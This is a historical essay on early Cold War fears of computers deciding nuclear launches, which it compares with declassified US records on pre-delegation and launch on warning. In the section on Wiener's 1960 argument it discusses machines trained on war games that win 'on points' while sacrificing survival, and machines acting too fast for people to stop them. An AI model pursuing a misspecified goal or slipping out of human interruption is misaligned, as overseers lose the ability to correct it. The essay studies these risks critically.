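# Early Cold War fears of automated nuclear launch, compared with the record

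## Where could a computer enter the decision to launch nuclear weapons?

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a government decides whether to use nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. In the late 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener began to warn that computers would come to make the decision or start a war by mistake, and other writers repeated the warning into the 1960s. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both built early-warning systems that used radars, and later satellites, with computers to turn their signals into reports for commanders.

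It is hard to check the warnings against what the two countries built. Much of the American record is still secret, and the National Security Archive (2019), a private group that publishes declassified government papers, describes Soviet nuclear strategy as "largely undocumented". The warnings are also vague, because a launch involves several steps and a computer can take part in any of them.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required of the Pentagon, divides an American launch decision into three phases: understanding the situation, choosing a course of action and directing the forces. Splitting the first and last phases each in two gives five steps: detecting an attack, assessing the report, deciding what to do, transmitting the order and firing.

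### An imagined attack

Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) sets out a timeline of those steps if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. Blair had been a launch officer for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, and later became a persistent critic of plans for quick launch. His timeline is an expert's reconstruction of modern procedure, so it does not show what would have happened in 1962 or 1983. The general sequence is older, though, and in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* he dated the launch protocol to the early 1960s.

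| Minutes after launch | What happens | Step | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the missiles' hot exhaust | Detecting | Machines |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Assessing | People, using machine data |
| 4–10 | If confidence is medium or high, officers reach the President; a senior commander explains the options and recommends one | Assessing and deciding | People |
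| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight; computers update the predicted targets | Detecting and assessing | Machines and people |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates | Deciding | A person |
| 17–20 | The Pentagon checks the President's identity and sends the order | Transmitting | People, through machines |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals | Firing | People |
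| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Firing | Machines |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | | |

The warning teams in the second row work at Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack.

Detecting a distant missile launch requires machines, because people in the United States cannot see a missile leave a silo in Siberia. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, described the sensors' abilities and limits in *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study of where to put a new missile. Satellites could count the launches almost at once, identify the types of missile from their brightness and locate the launch sites roughly. After a few more minutes, the data would show whether the missiles were heading for the middle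 of the country or also for the coasts. This early data could not show whether the Soviet Union had deliberately spared particular targets, which might be the best clue to its intentions. Radars near the United States could predict the points of impact much more precisely, but only about fifteen minutes after launch.

At the assessment stage, a person judges whether a report of an attack is true. A computer can compare signals and estimate how likely an attack is. If it replaced that person, its estimate would go to the President, or straight to the missiles, without anyone questioning it. The danger would depend on how often the system produces a false alarm, a report of an attack that is not taking place. Early in the Nixon administration, the White House analyst Lawrence Lynn reported that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, though he expected only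 about one false alarm a year from the new satellites. In a study that the National Security Archive published, analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas called the chance that two systems measuring different phenomena would produce matching false alarms "infinitesimal". Their argument holds for independent faults in sensors, but not for a fault in a computer that handles the reports from both systems.

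In the United States, the decision to launch belongs to the President, who holds launch authority (the recognised power to order nuclear weapons to be fired). A computer could present the facts or suggest a response. To replace the President, it would need a rule, written in advance, that specified which attack to order in response to particular warning data. A person would still have chosen the rule, perhaps years earlier, but no one would judge the situation at the time.

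Transmitting the order seems more clerical. According to Blair, a launch order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the time of launch, the chosen war plan, and the codes that unlock the weapons and prove the order genuine. Machines have to carry the order, which doesn't reduce the President's control over the decision, but a machine that could compose a valid order by itself would. People also make mistakes in transmission. Blair wrote that he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command relayed a practice launch order as a real one, though he gave no date and cited no document.

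Launch crews could be removed without changing who decides to launch. The Office of Technology Assessment described command posts that could send the order directly to the silos. Firing would then be automatic but still under human authority, and the system would lose the last people who might notice that something was wrong.

### Why missiles made automation tempting

A government still had time to think after its bombers had taken off. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the "Positive Control" system that President Eisenhower approved in 1958. Bombers could take off on a warning and circle at set points near Soviet territory until they were ordered to attack or return. A false alarm might therefore send the bombers up without starting a war.

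Missiles could not be recalled after launch. In July 1960 the planning staff of the National Security Council, the President's forum for defence and foreign policy, doubted that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on information from a warning system alone. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress, cites Blair's statement that nobody can reverse a launch order. Blair said that Minuteman missiles would be fired two minutes after an order for immediate attack, and submarine missiles fifteen minutes after.

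The first American intercontinental missiles, which burned liquid fuel, could take up to fifteen minutes to launch. The solid-fuel Minuteman soon reduced that to seconds. In October 1962 the Secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all be launched in thirty seconds. People were now the slow part of the launch process. In Blair's timeline, almost everything between minutes 1 and 22 is people talking to one another, checking codes or making decisions.

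The time available depended on the sensor and on where the missile came from. A land-based missile took about half an hour to fly between the two countries. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars that the United States deployed in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' notice. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene the President and his advisers, send an order and launch part of the force. Burr wondered whether this was feasible with the missiles of the day. The satellites of the early 1970s gave people more time, raising the notice of a land-based attack to nearly thirty minutes.

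Submarine-launched missiles left less time for a decision. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, missiles from submarines close to the American coast could reach the middle of the country in eight to fifteen minutes and coastal targets such as Washington in five to ten. On Blair's timeline, such a missile could destroy Washington before the President had finished hearing the options. A Pentagon study of mid-1981 considered a case in which attacks on the command system came only three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. It concluded that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, decide and send the order, according to a declassified text published by the National Security Archive.

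The most serious argument for automation is that if people cannot finish the work in the time available, a government that insists on responding within that time has to take some of the work away from them.

### Four ways to deal with the shortage of time

A government can remove the reason for a hasty launch by planning to ride out an attack, which means absorbing it and retaliating with the forces that survive. This works only if enough weapons survive and somebody can still command them. Chambers and colleagues made the same point about the present day, arguing that a President loses less by waiting when the forces are more survivable.

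Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any enemy warhead has landed. It saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it requires trusting the sensors. American officials argued for decades over whether saving the missiles justified that reliance.

"Launch under attack" should mean something different from launch on warning, but only some writers use it that way. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, defined it as launch after warning of an attack and "prior to first impact", which is the same as launch on warning. Burr's 2001 commentary used the phrase for a launch after nuclear explosions had been confirmed. The Soviet term that translates as "launch from under attack" also involved waiting for the first explosions. Readers who miss the difference may attribute one side's caution to the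 other.

Pre-delegation is permission given in advance for named commanders to use nuclear weapons if the leadership cannot be reached. It provides for a President being dead or out of contact by authorizing other people to decide, and it requires no computer.

None of these terms specifies how much a machine does. A President can order launch on warning after examining the evidence closely, and an engineer could in principle automate retaliation after the country has ridden out an attack. Critics have not always distinguished speed from automation. For example, *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine by left-wing American scientists, was subtitled "The Pentagon's Computer Game".

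### From informing to acting alone

For the old fears, the important question is how much a computer does before a person has to agree. At the lowest degree, it only provides information, such as showing a general where missiles are likely to land. Chambers and colleagues proposed this kind of help when they called for better "decision support", meaning clearer displays of critical information for a President in a crisis. At the next degree, the computer also recommends a response by ranking the options, as the head of Strategic Command does in Blair's timeline. The President can refuse the advice, though this may be hard with seven minutes to think and no other source of facts. Both degrees keep a human in the loop, so the machine cannot act until a person decides that it should.

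A computer could also be set to launch unless a person stopped it, rather than wait for an order. The Office of Technology Assessment considered such a scheme in 1981 as a response to a surprise attack that kills the political leadership. It said plainly that it was describing possible future systems, not the one the United States had. One option was to accept that a prompt launch would fail in this case and leave retaliation to submarines, bombers and cruise missiles. Another was to let launch authority pass to the crews of airborne command posts. The preset response was an intermediate option. The President would decide in advance what attack should answer each pattern of warning data, and that attack would go ahead unless the President or a successor intervened. The instructions might set only the probability of each response, and change from day to day, so that a spy who read them could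 not be sure what would happen.

The advisers noted that the crew of an airborne command post could carry out these instructions, or that engineers could have them "wired into" the missile force. The wired version would act unless someone stopped it. That safeguard is weakest in the situation the system was meant for, because a dead President cannot object, and if no successor could be reached in time either, the machine would act alone. In the version with a crew, the instructions could be in code, so the officers might carry out an attack without knowing what it was. They would then be present at the firing without having decided anything about the response, so having a person in the chain is poor evidence of human control.

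"Computers take over the launch" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. If it means that leaders depend on machines for nearly everything they know about an attack in progress, Blair's timeline already supports this for the modern United States, and the remaining questions are how often the machines have been wrong and who noticed. If it means that people merely approve what a computer reports, the relevant evidence is how officers and leaders acted when the report was false. Showing that a system would fire unless stopped requires knowing the procedure, including who could stop it and how many minutes they would have. Showing that a machine could launch by itself requires documents, or testimony from people who worked on the system, that trace a path from sensor to missile with no person along it who could refuse.

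## What did Wiener and his contemporaries predict?

Wiener made several predictions about computers and nuclear weapons between 1948 and his death in 1964, some more confidently than others. Others at the time worried less about clever machines than about a faulty radar, a burnt-out component or a general who lost his mind. It matters who predicted what, because evidence that settles one of these fears may not bear on the others.

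Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a control system for anti-aircraft guns. The system had to predict where a dodging aeroplane would be when the shell arrived. The Army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories, but Wiener later developed a general theory of control and communication in machines and living things, which he called cybernetics. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, writing in The New York Review of Books, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki outraged Wiener, and he resolved to have nothing more to do with government or industry. In January 1947 he announced in The Atlantic Monthly that he did not expect to publish anything that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

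The decision gave his warnings moral weight, but it probably cut off his access to secret information about the systems he warned about. He may have learned something secondhand, since MIT did a lot of work for the government and Wiener was famous there for wandering the campus and talking at length to anyone he met.

### A machine for governing

The idea of a computer that makes decisions of state entered Wiener's writing through a review of his book *Cybernetics*. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed the book in Le Monde in December 1948, a few weeks after it came out, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" (towards the governing machine). In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) calls the idea a dystopia from the birth of computing.

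Dubarle thought that the new computers probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. In his French text, reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021) by the technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre, he pointed out that machines for aiming anti-aircraft guns could already predict how a pilot under fire would move. A larger machine might collect figures on production, markets and public opinion, estimate how people would react to each possible measure, and choose the best one. Dubarle was drawing on game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The State would become the best-informed player in every human contest, and everyone else would have to choose between ruin and cooperation. He did not expect this soon, because in human affairs the rules change during the game. His example was the pollsters' failure to foresee President Truman's victory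 that autumn. He did not discuss the launch of nuclear weapons.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) quoted the review at length and disagreed with part of it. In the revised 1954 edition, he wrote that the governing machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. He worried about people using such machines to control others, and about leaders governing so mechanically that a machine might as well have drawn up their methods. He added that a sort of governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War. By this he meant officials who applied a mechanical technique to policy, and he said that no single computer was making the decisions. Steve Heims, who introduced a later printing, regretted the loss of the "bluntness and pungency" of some comments in the 1950 edition, so Wiener may have put parts of this more strongly at first.

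The book's military example was a chess-playing machine. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had proposed one that would look two moves ahead and score each resulting position by the pieces left, control of the board and how well the pieces protected one another. If a position was unstable, with an important piece about to be taken, the machine would look further ahead. Shannon suggested it might be a first step towards a machine that could evaluate military situations and pick the best move. Wiener called that "a most imminent and dangerous contingency".

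Wiener used two old stories, neither involving a breakdown, to explain why a machine that merely plays well could be dangerous. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener thought a machine that could not learn would carry out its instructions just as literally. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman frees an angry genie from a bottle. Wiener compared this genie to a machine that could learn, because nothing would oblige the machine to make the decisions its owners would have made.

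For the literal kind of machine, Wiener advised studying its rules beforehand and handing over a decision only if the rules were acceptable. The preset nuclear response that the Office of Technology Assessment considered in 1981 would be such a machine. Officials could read the whole rule before anyone connected it to a missile, though they might still fail to imagine a case in which it would do something terrible.

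Wiener had expressed the same worry in a 1949 essay for The New York Times, which the newspaper did not run. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote that machines would do what people actually asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The article also links the essay to a warning that autonomous weapons might win "a nominal victory on points". Those words almost exactly match a passage Wiener published in 1960, so they are poor evidence that he had already applied the argument to nuclear war in 1949.

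### The argument of 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) contains the fullest version of the case. Wiener gave it as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published an adapted text the following May. Only two paragraphs deal directly with nuclear weapons, and they depend on the rest of the article, which explains how a machine that learns could get out of control.

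Wiener began by arguing that a machine could get ahead of people without being cleverer than them, because it already worked faster and more precisely over a limited range of tasks. He thought people could criticise what a machine did, but might not understand it until long after it had finished. He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he reacts.

He then discussed how machines learn, using the checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM as his example. To score each legal move, a simple game-playing machine measures several features of the position, such as the pieces gained, their freedom to move and their command of the board, then multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. It plays the move with the highest score.

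If a game-playing machine's weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick can keep using it. A learning machine periodically stops to review its past games and search for the weights that fit the games that ended in a win. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, a machine could beat its programmer at checkers. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This claim is narrower than it sounds, because the machine could only play checkers and could still be switched off. The programmer had lost the ability to foresee its moves and much of his understanding of how it reached them.

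Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that people would use learning machines to "program the pushing of the button". "Program" could mean that a machine would work out the best moment to fire nuclear missiles and leave a person to act on the answer, or that it would fire them itself. Wiener did not say which he meant, and the machine would hold launch authority only in the second case.

Wiener next wrote that this was a field in which "automata of a non-learning character are probably already in use", but he named no system and gave no evidence. If the "field" was automated warfare in general, automatic gun control was enough to make the claim true, and Dubarle had described that as a working technology twelve years earlier. If Wiener meant the decision to fire nuclear weapons, he was making a startling allegation about the American or Soviet government.

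A learning machine also needs a record of past games, and no one had such a record for nuclear war. Wiener noted that humanity would probably be wiped out before there had been enough real wars to train the machine. Weapons were also changing so fast that the experience would be out of date by the time it was gathered. The programmers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, as armies train their officers.

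A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. Wiener argued that if this rule differs from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. To take an example that is not Wiener's, suppose a game awards a point for each enemy missile destroyed and deducts one for each missile lost, but ignores cities. Over many rounds, a machine might learn to score well by striking first in any serious crisis, because it would lose points for any missiles destroyed in their silos.

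Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough to prevent a mistake, because a person also has to know when to do it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles can be healthy but he falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible. The owner could stop it on any day, but he goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

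The factory is a useful example because its owner has plenty of time and lacks only information. The driver heading for the wall can see exactly what is wrong but has no time to react. A missile commander could face either problem or both, so it makes sense to test speed and information separately.

Wiener ended this part of the article by warning that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt, because it acts too fast and its actions cannot be undone, they had "better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. Missiles in flight fit this description well. He did not say that governments would build such a machine or that stating the right purpose was impossible.

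Each part of the argument can be true or false independently of the others. The points about speed and information apply to fixed rules as well as learning machines, because a fixed rule that fires within seconds would leave people just as little time. The point about war games applies only to a machine that learns from them. The claim about automata already in use could be false without weakening the other points.

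### How much did Wiener know?

Wiener returned to the subject in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface he dated August 1963. He wrote that he knew "nothing to contradict the assumption" that Russia, the United States or both were "toying with the idea" of letting learning machines choose the moment to fire. He had stayed away from military work since the 1940s, so his knowing nothing to the contrary is weak evidence that either country was considering it.

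In February 1964, a few weeks before he died, Wiener said in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that he had "no doubt" people were considering the problem of when to push the button "from the learning-machine point of view". He reasoned that such ideas were current and that he would be surprised if nobody had pursued them. He sounded firmer than he had in 1960 but made a weaker claim, since he had then thought that automata of some kind were probably in use and now said only that people were considering the learning kind.

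The book and the interview are more valuable for their account of the people around the machine. Wiener pointed out that nobody was an expert in nuclear war, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Estimates of the deaths, hunger and disease were guesses. People who guessed low could present themselves as patriots, and if war came to seem pointless, generals would lose their purpose and missile companies their market. Errors in scoring a war game would therefore tend to make war look survivable.

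Wiener named nobody in that passage, but he had in mind estimates like Herman Kahn's. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that Kahn calculated a nuclear war would kill 40 to 80 million American civilians, and argued that with proper preparation the survivors could soon restore nearly their old standard of living. Kahn also reported that most Americans would accept between 10 and 60 million casualties in a total war. A programmer who took those figures as the limit of acceptable loss would be training the machine to apply the same limit.

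Wiener also discussed "failsafe" devices, which are designed to fail harmlessly. A pump that breaks down, for instance, should empty itself rather than explode. He thought the technique was necessary against dangers that engineers already understood, but of very little use against a danger that nobody had recognised.

He also worried that people would use machines to avoid responsibility. People facing a terrible decision like to shift responsibility for it, he wrote, which is why some of the rifles in a firing squad contain blanks. He was sure that the official who pushed the button in the last atomic war would ease his conscience in this way, and a machine that nobody fully understood would make that easier. Keeping a human in the loop would not address this concern, because that person could still blame the machine.

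Wiener still saw a use for computers in decisions about nuclear launch. In the interview he asked for systems that would show what would follow from pushing the button under many different circumstances and, "importantly, tell us when not to push the button". When the interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he replied "If we let them", adding that they would do so only if people created a setup that allowed it. Earlier he had said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, the result would be suicide and not assassination.

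Later writers have sometimes made Wiener sound more certain than he was. Hong, citing the article in Science, says Wiener warned that an "electronic brain" would decide to start a war. The article contains neither that phrase nor a flat prediction of that kind.

### Accident, miscalculation and madness

Most people who feared an unintended nuclear war were not thinking of learning machines. President Kennedy told the United Nations in September 1961 that a nuclear sword hung over everyone by a thread that could be cut "by accident or miscalculation or by madness".

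The Soviet government had complained about the first two dangers in April 1958, after American press reports that bombers had set off for the Soviet Union when unidentified signals appeared on radar screens. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet Foreign Minister, pointed out that meteors and electronic interference showed up on Soviet screens as well. If Soviet bombers also took off each time, the two air fleets might detect each other, and each side might take the other's precautions as proof that a real attack had begun. His complaint was partly propaganda, but the reasoning was sound. The American answer relied on Positive Control.

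According to Hong, Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war could start and thought the most likely was an accident, such as a false alarm, a mechanical fault or a human error. Fear of such accidents spread beyond specialists. In Pomona, California, missile test launches opened automatic garage doors, and residents wondered whether opening a garage door might launch a missile.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, warned that forces ready for instant retaliation could start a war by mistake. He made his most exact forecast, "We'll all be dead in a week", during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but it was about the quarrel between the American and Soviet governments rather than an accidental war.

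Some of Wiener's contemporaries treated an accident as bound to happen. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow argued that a sane person would choose the risks of restricting nuclear weapons over the certainty of disaster without restriction. Such claims assume that small risks accumulate. If the chance of an accidental war were one in a hundred every year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about two in five. But nobody knew the yearly figure, and it could fall if governments improved their safeguards or rise in a crisis. Snow's certainty would be justified only over a very long period in which the risk never fell close to zero.

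Kahn also invented the machine that became a symbol of automated war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he imagined a device able to destroy all human life, buried out of reach and connected to a computer. The computer would receive signals from sensors across the United States and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. The enemy would know that no one could cancel the response, so the threat would be completely believable.

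The Doomsday Machine is the period's purest example of a machine that decides. Unlike Wiener's, it would not learn or look for a strategy, and would follow one simple rule that everyone knew in advance. It would act only when it detected explosions, so a false radar signal could not trigger it, though a fault in its sensors or wiring might.

Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to show what was wrong with judging a deterrent only by how well it frightened the enemy, and did not propose building it. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill far too many people, with no chance for a person to intervene. Kahn found that almost everyone he described the idea to rejected it, and according to Hong, he concluded that it lacked strategic utility. Many readers instead took the discussion as a sign that machines alone might start a nuclear war. Hong sees a strong resemblance between the machine and "Sunday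 Punch", a secret American nuclear strategy of the 1950s. The resemblance is limited, because people would have had to order that attack.

Novelists and film-makers gave the public more vivid versions of these fears. In Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), a dying American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own initiative. The equipment works as designed, and the danger comes from a general whom nobody can quickly overrule.

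*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that became a film in 1964, begins when a tiny condenser burns out at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Omaha. The malfunction leads to a hydrogen bomb being dropped on Moscow. A group of bombers attacks because its crews receive a false signal, follow their training exactly, and refuse to believe the people who try to call them back, not because a computer decides to start a war.

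Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) took its plot from *Red Alert* and its Doomsday Machine from Kahn, who was also a model for the title character. A mad general orders an attack, a damaged radio keeps one bomber from hearing the recall, and the Soviet machine responds automatically to the explosion. The disaster requires the human act, the equipment failure and the automated response together. Neither *Red Alert* nor *Fail-Safe* has a computer that chooses war by itself. *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a well-known film about a computer that takes over, came out only in 1970.

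### What did the critics answer?

Samuel replied to Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960. He wrote that "A machine is not a genie" and that it has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from the programmer's rules, and that only what someone has put in comes out, apart from the occasional malfunction.

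Samuel's reply answers the idea that computers might want to rule better than it answers Wiener's war game, in which the machine has no wishes and pursues exactly the victory that someone told it to pursue. A machine that carries out intentions specified in advance is very close to the Monkey's Paw. The two men did disagree about originality. Wiener thought it significant that a checkers program could beat its programmer, while Samuel, who had written the program, maintained that whatever it did came from the rules he had given it. Both could be right, since people often fail to foresee what follows from their own rules. An official deciding whether to connect such a machine to missiles would care more about whether it could surprise its makers than about whose intention it was carrying out. Samuel also made an exception for malfunctions, which would cover the accident in *Fail-Safe*.

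Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the new field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified", because computers had contributed so much to human progress. He did not mention nuclear weapons, so his verdict hardly bears on the launch decision. Samuel also contrasted Wiener's late warnings with a calmer 1952 paper, in which Wiener attributed the danger to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". But Wiener said much the same in his 1964 interview, so his view had changed less than Samuel suggested.

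Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, raised a different objection, asking what gave scientists any authority on the subject. He wrote that, to his knowledge, none of the physicists, chemists and the logician who had signed a famous statement by Russell in 1955 had made an empirical study of the military operations likely in a nuclear war. Wiener was open to the same criticism, and his remark that there were no experts in atomic war amounts to a reply. Which of them was right depends on the question. Without fighting a war, analysts can find out how often a radar gives false alarms or how long an order takes to reach a silo, but they cannot measure how leaders would behave when frightened or what would remain of a country afterwards, both of which a war game has to score.

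In *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963), the philosopher Sidney Hook argued that the novelists Burdick and Wheeler had misdescribed the Air Force's safeguards and presented an unlikely accident as inevitable. They had claimed in their preface that the laws of probability guaranteed such an accident eventually. Hook had a good case on both points. Under Positive Control, bombers that lost contact with their headquarters would go home, so a dead component should have stopped the attack. The plot needs a rarer fault that produces a convincing order to proceed. Nor can anyone infer from the laws of probability that a disaster will happen within a particular period without knowing how likely it is. Still, Hook's argument depended on the safeguards working as their designers intended, and Wiener had already warned that such devices protect only against failures that someone has thought of.

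### Six claims to test

The warnings and stories contain six claims that can be compared with what governments built and what happened to them. Some are forecasts, which are wrong if the predicted event never happens. Others are warnings about what will follow if people take a certain step, and these are not refuted if people decide not to take it. If no government ever gave a learning machine control of its missiles, for example, Wiener's warning about war games would remain untested in that setting, and the peace would not be evidence against it.

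Snow and *Fail-Safe* presented disaster from false signals as a certainty, while Kahn and Kennedy described it as a danger. Decades without a nuclear war weaken the claim of certainty but are much weaker evidence against the claim of danger, because a real risk can exist for a long time without causing a disaster. The number of false alarms, and how close each came to causing a launch, is better evidence.

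| Claim | Forecast or warning? | Where the danger lies | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will hold launch authority | Hedged forecast | A machine that decides | A system able to launch with no person in a position to refuse |
| Automata are already in use | Statement about 1960, offered as probable | A machine that decides, or one that merely assists, depending on the reading | Records of what computers did in American and Soviet forces at the time |
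| Speed will defeat human control | Conditional warning, for machines that act fast and irrevocably | People who know what is wrong but have no time | Cases in which people had the power to stop a machine and acted too late |
| Operators will lack the information to intervene | Conditional warning, for machines whose workings people cannot follow | People who cannot tell whether the machine is right | What other evidence officers had during false alarms, and how soon |
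| False signals will start a war | Forecast in the strong version, statement of risk in the weak one | A machine that errs and people who believe it | The number of false alarms and how close each came to a launch |
| Machines trained on war games will choose ruin | Conditional warning, for games whose scoring omits what people value | A machine that plays well by the wrong standard | The choices computers make in simulated wars, and the rules that reward them |

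## Did the United States ever let a computer launch nuclear weapons?

Declassified documents and accounts by former officers and engineers describe no American computer that could launch nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union without a person's order. The United States came much closer to automated launch with its air defense weapons. In the early 1960s, a computer could launch a nuclear-armed anti-aircraft missile once an operator had assigned it a target, under permission the President had given in advance.

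Censors have removed many of the passages that would matter most, so the first of these findings could still change. The documents also cover officials' arguments much better than they cover how the equipment worked.

### Who could give the order

Launch authority belonged to the President, but he could share it. Under *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 policy paper included in The President and the Bomb, American forces would use nuclear weapons "as authorized by the President", who would also decide what permission to give in advance.

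Eisenhower's first advance permission to use nuclear weapons was for air defence, in instructions that Burr (2001) dates to the mid-1950s. A February 1957 draft of *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, in The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and to necessary military targets. It also required them to report any use to the President immediately.

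In late 1959 Eisenhower went further and approved instructions that let top commanders respond quickly with nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Secretary of Defense also received this authority (National Security Archive, 2001).

The conditions were strict, judging by the parts that are still readable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* went to the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. One passage covers the case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", officers have confirmed it by procedures the President approved, and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs. Censors have removed the rest of the sentence, which presumably stated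 what the commander could then do. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

A radar warning alone would not meet the condition that an attack had occurred. Blair told the National Security Archive in 2019 that commanders under these instructions would have had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction.

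Pre-delegation meant more people could start a nuclear war, and some might do so because of a broken telephone link. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day. He reportedly passed his permission down to subordinate commanders, who often lost contact with him.

It is still uncertain how far the permission spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, which covered the heavily censored papers, reported signs that Kennedy and Johnson continued the instructions, but it could not establish how many commanders held them.

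The National Security Archive wrote that presidents were willing to authorise the "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. "Automatic" here means that officers could use the weapons without asking the President first, not that a computer would act for them.

Coded locks tightened the control over nuclear weapons that pre-delegation had loosened. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A locked weapon will not arm without the right code, so a soldier or thief who has only the weapon cannot use it. The Air Force later also put a coded control on its Minuteman missiles. Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman codes to all zeros and left them that way until 1977, which would have made the control worthless.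 The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code.

A lock can only prevent a launch. A commander with advance permission would still need the code, so a government that wanted both locks and advance permission had to store codes where commanders could get them after Washington was destroyed. A code also protects against faulty equipment, because a stray electrical signal is very unlikely to contain the right one.

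The public heard more about control than about delegation. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force produced *SAC Command Post*, a film meant to counter *Dr. Strangelove* by showing that an unauthorised launch could not trigger a nuclear war. The film was unclassified, so it could hardly have mentioned the secret instructions. The National Security Archive, which put the film online, found that the Air Force never used it publicly.

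### Firing on a warning

American officials began to argue about launch on warning before they had many missiles. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised Eisenhower on science, told him that sensors that detected enemy missiles at takeoff would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. The documents in this dispute come mostly from the National Security Archive. Many are secret memoranda, in which officials had little reason to sound cautious for the public's benefit.

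General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, wanted a missile force that could react two to five minutes after a warning. Gerard Smith, who directed policy planning at the State Department, pointed out that Norstad also wanted the missiles to be able to survive an attack, and asked why they would then need "instant reaction". The National Security Council planners who worried in July 1960 about missiles that nobody could recall also doubted that the new radars would give warning that was both early and reliable. They considered it "essential" not to fire on a false warning.

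Robert McNamara reportedly rejected launch on warning outright. In a later interview, Jack Ruina recalled being present when General Bernard Schriever, who ran Air Force weapons development, told McNamara that launch on warning was a reason to deploy MIDAS, a planned system of warning satellites. Ruina said McNamara was "furious" and replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he was Secretary of Defense and Kennedy was President, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. No written record of Schriever's argument has turned up. McNamara did decide against deploying MIDAS in August 1962, but his known reasons were its cost, its overlap with other systems and the protection that hardened silos already gave.

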